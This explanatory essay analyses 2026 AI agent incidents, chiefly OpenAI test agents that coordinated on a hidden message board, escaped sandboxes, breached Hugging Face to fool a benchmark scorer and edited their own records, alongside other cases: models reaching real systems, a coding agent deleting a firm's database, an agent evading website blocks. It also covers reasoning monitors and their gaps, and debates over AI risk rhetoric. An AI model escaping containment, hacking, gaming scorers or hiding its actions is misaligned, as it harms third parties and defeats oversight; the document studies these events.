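The post's main objection is that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that information readers cannot use the 43% to correct the 3.1%, and the two figures also come from different tests. Awareness alone seems unlikely to explain the whole fall from 39%, since Opus 5.5 had a lower awareness score than Mythos 5.2 but almost the same low rate, though the published numbers are not enough to rule it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

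Researchers could measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour by presenting the same temptation twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. The suspicion could make behaviour worse, since a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation may be less careful with them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

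## Incidents in which AI agents caused harm nobody intended

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do either, and nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. An unreleased research model caused most of the trouble, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards on its public models to measure the models' full hacking ability. It meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access.

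OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to 12 May. During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal software download service asking for it. Other agents later used the service as a message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know the board existed. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

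By 8 July, the agents had a new board. They used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to escape their sandboxes and, between 10 and 13 July, to get into Hugging Face's systems. Some then went back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers there.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an OpenAI alarm flagged unusual activity on its own systems. OpenAI's investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

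On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published an analysis. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) relays their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

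The known damage was small for an attack of that size. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) reports that they also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, which many other companies download. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

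OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers. But METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that by then the agents could already produce an answer to any task and were concerned about the automated scorer instead. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

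The hardest tasks seem to have caused much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

### Competing explanations

Observers quoted in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

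The incident meets only half of Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. The agents were outside anyone's control, because OpenAI did not know for 11 days what they were doing, but there was a clear way to regain control. Once OpenAI's staff knew, they began stopping the tests, and they later deactivated and encrypted the research model. The agents had altered some records of their own actions, but mainly to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's ability to regain control is only partly reassuring, because it could not stop the agents until it noticed what they were doing.

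Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought "rogue" was the wrong word. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he said that the agent did what OpenAI had asked, but did it by cheating. That fits the agents' motive, which was to get a good score, as in other cases of reward hacking. Nothing in the reports suggests a grudge against Hugging Face.

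But Woodward was speaking the day after OpenAI's announcement, and details published in August make the phrase "what OpenAI had asked" harder to defend. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Other agents left the board because they considered the hacking unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals would be odd if the task had plainly called for the attack. Hobbhahn told Stokel-Walker that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the test. However, OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot check what the agents' instructions ruled out.

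The computer scientist Cal Newport gave a more mundane explanation in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* An agent is a fairly simple program that runs in a loop, prompting a language model for the next step and then carrying it out. Newport first described the "swarm" as a way of managing prompts, in which one loop hands parts of its work to others. After readers objected, he added on 1 September that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops. The correction matters because the agents were supposed to be working on separate tasks and had found their own way to cooperate. OpenAI thinks they cooperated because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks.

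Newport also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, and that models may imitate science fiction about rogue AI. This is a good reason not to treat the agents' messages as reliable accounts of their motives, but it doesn't cast doubt on the break-in, which Hugging Face recorded on its own systems. Newport expected agents running in long loops to drift towards a garbled version of their goal. Some agents did stop working on their own tasks to collect passwords for the group, but many pursued one mistaken idea about the scorer quite competently for days.

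An agent is just as dangerous when it is described as a loop, and Newport did not argue otherwise. Newport wanted companies to stop these experiments and regulators to hold them strictly liable for the damage. The more dramatic language also has a drawback. Critics complained that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility by describing the agents' message boards as AI "civilizations", Fortune (2026) reports.

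Security specialists mostly blamed ordinary security failures. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne says such hacks deserve serious attention, but people are using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour, though this sacrifices some speed and capability. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed.

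OpenAI's own findings support them. The company already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. The estimate for the monitoring software is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident, and it may miss a different kind of attack. In October, METR reported that two testers had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks.

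Poor security explains why the attack got so far, but not why the agents attempted it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models trying to solve hard tasks with strategies that conflicted with its intentions.

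Both explanations can be true, and they imply different remedies. Isolation and monitoring would have limited this attack whatever the agents' reasons. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible would also help where no security team is watching.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The independent analysis had a narrow scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI asked them to concentrate on 7 to 13 July, gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in their report.

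Those dates cover most of the attack on Hugging Face but exclude the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May and most of the agents' later activity on the company's network. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, for information about both. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

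Two US senators have sought more information from OpenAI. Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, and Richard Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182). A Senate letter with that September deadline, published by Capitol Releases, asks OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents escaped containment and to say whether it withheld information from the outside investigators. It also asks how the company overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

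### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led to others. TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, a testing company, ran the test environment, which was misconfigured. Claude's instructions described a simulation, which excuses some of its behaviour, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that it had probably reached a real system.

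A week later, Meta confirmed a similar incident, also in an environment run by Irregular. Press reports said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an unnamed company and altered its internal systems. According to The News, Irregular told Reuters that the same error had caused the incident and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

OpenAI's agents had to break out to reach the internet, while people had accidentally given the Anthropic and Meta models a connection. Those two companies' cases are therefore weaker evidence that models can escape, though they do show what models may do once they are online. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) blurs this difference by grouping the Meta case with those at competing companies and saying that in each one the models "gained internet access".

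On 18 June, in an earlier case that did not involve a hacking test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* entry. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told the Australian parliament that the company had added monitoring so that staff could intervene immediately if models in training used the internet in forbidden ways, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2026). This case makes it harder to argue that agents attack outside systems only when told to hack something.

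Government testers at AISI reported in August that one of their agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using fake identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI asked people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", since the agent had not escaped from its sandbox, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

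### Failures in everyday work

Agents with too much access are a bigger worry for ordinary users than agents that escape. In spring 2026, a coding agent trying to fix a mismatch in login details deleted the live database and backups of the American software firm PocketOS in nine seconds, according to its founder's account in *Gone in 9 seconds* (Williams, 2026). This resembles the case of the invented office agent that deleted signed contracts, but that agent's firm could rely on backups, which are a weak defence if an agent can delete them too.

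Much smaller harms follow the same pattern. An AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, cited the case to warn about agents that complete a task in ways their users never approved (ASD, 2026).

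An agent can also cause harm through advice alone. *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* (Braue, 2026) reports a serious security incident at Meta in which an engineer followed an agent's bad technical advice. Meta said that engineers should stay sceptical of such advice. Requiring a person to approve every action would not have helped much, because a person did approve this one.

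### What incident records can and cannot show

One well-documented incident is enough to show that agents can leave a test environment, cooperate without instructions and break into another company, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before July. The incident does not show how often agents would do this, because estimating a rate also requires knowing how many times they could have done it and did not.

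Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to interpret because a model could reach a real system only if the connection was open. Among runs with an open connection, the rate would be one in ten if there were 60 such runs and one in a thousand if there were 6,000. Even the correct figure would apply to hacking tests, in which the model had instructions to attack something, and would be little help in judging agents given ordinary tasks such as sorting invoices.

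Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. If companies report five incidents one year and 20 the next, but agents do ten times as much work in the second year, the rate per task has fallen by 60%. Better detection could also explain the rise, as with the accounts that Anthropic banned. Some searches do find many incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published two months before the Hugging Face attack, documented 44 in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or leaving a sandbox.

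US law does little to make the records more complete. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Booth reports that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature's original version would have required disclosure, but that lobbying weakened it. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) also identifies this gap in reporting requirements for incidents that are serious but not catastrophic.

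Public databases also lack the details that explain an incident. The OECD's incident monitor covers the Hugging Face attack in a three-sentence, AI-generated summary, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which mentions neither the message board nor the missed warnings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that most AI incident reporting relies on public information, which leaves out the agent's reasoning and browsing history. It contrasts this with aviation, where formal systems collect extensive data on accidents and near misses.

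The agent's own records may also be unreliable, since some of OpenAI's agents edited theirs. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as they protect critical security systems.

Past incidents also give little evidence of how bad a future one could be. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage partly because of what the agents were trying to do and whose systems they entered. Equally persistent agents could do much more harm in a hospital's network, but a hospital has different defences, which this attack did not test. Treating the damage so far as the maximum would be another case of the "Lucretius problem". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. A forecast of something so much larger needs evidence for each step beyond what has already happened.

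### METR's proposal for investigations

METR published a plan for better incident investigations on 28 July, a month before its report on the attack. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the plan.

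Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

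METR wants investigators not only to read transcripts but also to be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would come closest to a controlled experiment on the cause, but it could be expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

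METR has an interest in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate to do the work. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, partly to investigate AI incidents. It also depends on companies for access, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. The case for outside scrutiny still holds, but both points are reasons to want more than one investigator.

TechFeed reports that Anthropic has since asked METR to examine its own incidents, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate in September. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company still decides whether to invite investigators and what they may see. Fortune argues for a regulator that could open investigations itself and compel companies to hand over evidence.

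## Evidence about the warnings: history, incentives, rhetoric and forecasts

Few people read benchmark papers or incident reports. Most hear about AI threats from executives, officials, journalists and campaigners, and hear doubts about those threats from sceptics. The motives, rhetoric and past predictions of all these people are also indirect evidence about the danger.

### Five sceptical claims

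Sceptics who call the warnings exaggerated can mean different things. If someone warns that AI will help a gang shut down a hospital, one sceptic might reply that no AI model can write the attack. Another might think a model could, but expect the gang to fail because it cannot recruit members or collect a ransom. A third might trust the hospital's backups. A fourth might complain that the hospital already uses software that treats some patients unfairly, and that this gets no attention. A fifth might point out that the person giving the warning sells security software.

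The replies about the model, the gang and the backups are relevant to how likely the attack is. The complaint about unfair software is about priorities, and the remark about the salesman is about whom to believe, so both could be correct even if the hospital is in danger.

Each claim has well-known defenders:

- AI cannot do it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make major advances in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.
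- AI can do it, but other bottlenecks prevent serious harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new abilities take a long time to change the world, because people and organisations have to change too.
- Known controls are enough. Matt Hartman, the former CISA official, came close to this view when he said that companies can already monitor agents and limit their permissions.
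- The warnings distract from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender says companies point to dangers to humanity to draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).
- The warnings serve the people who make them. "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something," writes the entrepreneur Stephen Messer in *The death of humanity* (2026).

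Marcus doubted that AI could do original mathematics but also warns that AI agents may attack infrastructure. These views are consistent because an attacker does not need a tool that can do original mathematics. For the same reason, Marcus's mistake about mathematics is weak evidence about whether the warning is right.

The claim about distraction is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not measure how legislators or research funders divide their limited time and money, so the warnings could still distract them.

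### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most developed sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that both utopian and dystopian writing tends to treat AI as something like a separate species, and they reject that view.

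Their argument starts with how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay separate four stages, each with its own pace: the invention of a method, its development into products, early use, and the slow adaptation of people and institutions. For example, language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps with it are early users. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. So rapid progress on benchmarks need not bring rapid change to hospitals or banks.

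Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In their view, what matters for control is power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than intelligence, and people decide how much power to give an AI system. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model, where attacks arrive. In phishing, for example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm depends on facts outside the request. The recipient's email system can check the sender and the link, and can detect when thousands of people receive the same message. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. For catastrophic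 risks in general, they recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb attacks and failures whichever model caused them.

The record of misuse partly supports them. The espionage group of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by splitting its operation into harmless-looking tasks, and a developer's filters do not protect anyone from an open-weight model. But the big advantage of filters at the source is that a single company can protect everybody at once. OpenAI's ordinary filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress on ExploitGym. Downstream defences depend on thousands of clinics and small firms all protecting themselves, and many of them have old equipment and no security staff. Such defences also seem weak against a pathogen, since the last of them would be treating people who are already ill.

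The argument about slow adoption is also weaker for criminals, because a gang can download a model and try it the same evening, while a hospital has to buy an AI product, test it and train its staff. Criminals have bottlenecks, such as laundering money, but they differ from the ones that slowed the electrification of factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that readers who found the "normal technology" thesis more appealing after being disappointed by GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. The thesis depends on how quickly people adopt AI and how much control they keep, so the strength of any one model is weak evidence for or against it. This is reasonable, but it makes the thesis slow to test.

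The security incidents of 2026 were a harder test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which OpenAI's agents tried to upload malware to a software repository. They observe that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, a failure to make models pursue what their developers intend.

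The Hugging Face case fits their emphasis on downstream defences fairly well, because the company stopped the intrusion before the developer knew its own agents were responsible. But Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who investigate intrusions, and most small firms have no such staff.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the same kind of argument as Messer's, except that it cites wishful thinking instead of profit. The essay also does not justify leaving AI unregulated, because, as a review in the law journal Jotwell points out, its argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

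### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when somebody successfully presents it as one. A speaker with some authority tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something they value, and that only emergency measures can save it. If the audience agrees, the government can take steps that people would not normally accept. If the audience does not agree, the speaker has only made a "securitising move".

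For example, a government can treat migration as a question of jobs and housing or as an invasion, even if the number of migrants stays the same. The theory is therefore useful for studying how politicians talk, but it cannot settle whether a danger is real, because somebody would also have to persuade the public of a real danger, such as an approaching asteroid.

AI is partway through this process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training of AI models. This would be an unusual power over private research, but the proposal is not quite an emergency measure, because Amodei wants to create the power through ordinary legislation and opposes a general pause.

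Cybersecurity has a similar history of warnings. In 1991, the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012, the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said attackers could derail trains, contaminate cities' water and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Researchers call such scenarios "cyber-doom". Nothing of that kind happened to the US in the following decade.

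People who warned about cyberattacks were right that the harm would grow, but the worst scenarios were far too dramatic. Hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian homes and businesses for a few hours in 2015. The NotPetya attack followed in 2017, and in 2021 a ransomware gang caused a major American fuel pipeline to shut for several days. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson compared worst-case scenarios for cyberattacks with real blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing. People in those events mostly coped and helped each other instead of panicking as the scenarios assumed.

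This history is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who is quick to predict the collapse of society from a successful hack. It is weaker evidence about how often AI warnings will turn out to be wrong. Officials repeated much the same prediction for decades, and those repetitions should not count as dozens of separate failures. They also usually said what attackers "could" do, which no outcome can contradict. Some warnings may have prevented the harm by persuading companies to improve their defences.

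Sceptics sometimes treat such episodes as evidence of a general rule. The Center for Data Innovation's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes a cycle in which the public knows little about a new technology, alarm spreads to policymakers and the fears later pass. The think tank asserts that alarmists' emotional rhetoric about the effects of generative AI "inevitably proves false". But people tend to use "panic" only for fears that came to nothing, so a fair count would also include early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol, which were right.

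CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces the fear of AI to films about nuclear war and uncontrolled science after 1945, and to a more recent loss of faith that democracies can manage change. This history may well explain why audiences find the warnings believable, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent can break into a company.

### The French supermarket attack

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets. Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026), citing French television, reports that they remotely started continuous defrost cycles and set the target temperature to 50°C, causing losses of several million euros. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the hackers targeted older software on controllers made by the Danish company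 Danfoss.

Eleven days later, Marcus published a post about AI agents and American banks that also mentioned the refrigerators. The next day, Lawson (2026) critiqued the post in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, using four categories from his earlier work on cybersecurity.

Conflation means treating quite different threats as one. Marcus's post covered AI agents getting into bank accounts, attacks in Japan that might have involved Chinese models, a Latin American "cybercartel", deepfakes and disinformation. Lawson objects that grouping these together makes the threat seem larger and makes it harder to respond to, since a bank and a school need different protection. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) similarly argue that when critics of the industry protest against "AI" as if it were a single agent, they reinforce the companies' own hype.

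Strategic ambiguity means using vague wording that lets readers draw their own conclusions. Words such as "ominously" and "mayhem" suggest severe harm without describing it. Marcus also wrote that agents "may have" facilitated the refrigerator attack. Readers who already expect AI attacks will probably remember the incident as one.

Appropriation is using the fear that one event caused to support a warning about something else. In the extreme case, the writer attributes the event to a cause without evidence. For the refrigerator claim, Marcus linked to a Wikipedia page that did not mention AI agents. Experts had told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that their owners had needlessly left exposed to the internet. Lawson also criticises the Associated Press, which acknowledged in a story that nobody knew whether AI was involved, but then quoted an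 engineering professor, Varun Chandrasekaran, who raised the possibility that an AI company's experiment had caused the attack.

Determinism means presenting a possible future as settled. Chandrasekaran, for example, said that people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI. Lawson notes that AI companies also do this, and that their critics often do it while complaining about it.

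Later evidence mostly supports Lawson on the refrigerators. *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that two pro-Russian groups claimed the attacks on 4 November. Five days later, France's foreign minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards and put the number of sites at 700, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). Prosecutors cited the use of Farsi and internet addresses in Iran. Hackers can fake both, but an escaped experiment now seems a very unlikely explanation. The Iranian unit might still have used AI for part of the work, such as finding exposed controllers, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

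Lawson's category "strategic" implies that a writer is being vague on purpose, but readers cannot tell this from the text alone. Marcus may have been hedging. It is more practical to check whether the writer gives any reason for the possibility. The Associated Press at least told readers that the matter was unclear, while Marcus offered a link that did not support the claim.

A badly argued warning can still turn out to be right. The FBI's November warning about ARTEX and Google's report on an automated attack system support Marcus's broader point better than the refrigerator example does.

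Sceptics have rhetorical habits too. "Panic", "doom" and "hype" all suggest that a fear is baseless before anyone has examined it. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats "normal" as a rhetorical choice as well. Treating MIT Sloan's withdrawn ransomware paper as proof that criminals gain nothing from AI would also be conflation.

### Who gains from the warnings

The argument about incentives has two versions. The first is that a company calls its product dangerous as marketing, to advertise the product's power. Bender called the companies' alarming statements part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. A law might require tests that a rich company can afford and a new competitor cannot. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the education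 company DeepLearning.AI, accuses some companies of both, though its author respects people who sincerely fear extinction.

Anthropic is the obvious test of the marketing argument. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and published the proposals for legislation in November. On 19 November, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares ended their first day up 17%.

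The sale shows that talk of catastrophe did not scare off investors, but not that it attracted them, because Anthropic also had fast-growing revenue and some of the best models available. Amodei's proposals could even have lowered the price, since investors were paying for growth that a slowdown would delay. The price fell below $83 within a week and was about 45% above that level by 4 December, so it is too erratic to show the effect of any one statement.

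The companies' statements about particular products are better evidence. If the marketing argument is right, they should overstate what their models can do, but Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's exploits largely held up. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack are harder to explain as advertising, because they described warning signs that the company had missed for weeks. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had little choice but to admit it.

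David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing. It would also place evaluators inside the leading companies and make those companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Some of this would hurt Anthropic. Closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking by only about four to seven months, so a company that waited up to three months while foreign developers did not could lose much of its advantage. But rules that made every leading American company wait would largely preserve their ranking and reduce some of what they spend on racing each other. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, backed Amodei's September call. Their support would make sense if they are worried, but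 also if they all want to spend less on competing.

Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on which companies the law covers, who designs the tests and whether a newcomer could pass them. Speeches and essays rarely settle these details. The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act says that lobbying weakened it, which suggests that companies do not always welcome regulation.

### Why a motive does not refute a warning

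A motive to exaggerate a danger is a reason to ignore a company's warning and look for other evidence, but it is not evidence that the warning is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a company would issue the same warning whether it was real or not. The warning carries no information, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. Lowering it would make sense only if the company were less likely to give the warning when the danger was real.

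People who play down the danger may also have something to gain. Anyone who invests in AI or sells it may benefit from weaker regulation, and a commentator can build an audience as easily by mocking the warnings as by issuing them. These motives don't make either side's claims false.

Warnings deserve more weight when people give something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). People who resign normally give up their salary and any shares they have not yet earned, and Anthropic was about two months from its record share sale. Publicly criticizing an employer can also make it harder to find another job in the industry.

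If an employee in this position would speak out 30% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it is not, a reader who put the chance of real danger at 20% should raise it to 60% after hearing the employee's warning. These numbers are invented, and the 5% is probably too low. Employees can be sincere and mistaken, and those who see no problem do not resign in public, so reporters never hear from them. Some people also value the attention a resignation brings.

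The value of a resignation as evidence also depends on what the employee could observe. Someone who worked at Anthropic knows firsthand how carefully the company behaves, but not whether AI will cause extinction, since nobody has direct knowledge of that. On that question, Coxon's resignation is mainly evidence of sincerity.

### Who predicted AI progress correctly

Checking past forecasts is a more objective way to judge the warnings than examining motives. Todd, who co-founded the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated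 it, and only slightly.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

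Todd has long argued that powerful AI may arrive soon, and chose which forecasts to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a less dramatic picture. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts for two other tests were fairly close. The clear exception was Cybench, which is relevant to security because it tests hacking, and where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

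These results weaken one sceptical claim, that AI cannot do it. They also weaken the marketing argument, because company leaders' predictions about progress were only slightly too bold. Todd suggests that people would have forecast progress quite well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

### Why progress does not settle the question of harm

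Forecasting harm from AI requires predicting what AI will be able to do, who will use that ability, what defenders will do and what would have happened anyway. Suppose a forecaster expects that by next year AI will solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks and criminals will use it to shut down 100 hospitals. If AI solves 90% of the tasks and criminals shut down five hospitals, the forecaster has badly underestimated AI's ability but overestimated the harm twentyfold.

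Something like this has already happened with jobs. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article on a conservative news site, that AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs and that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Todd's own scoring similarly shows that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, though they were wrong about mathematics.

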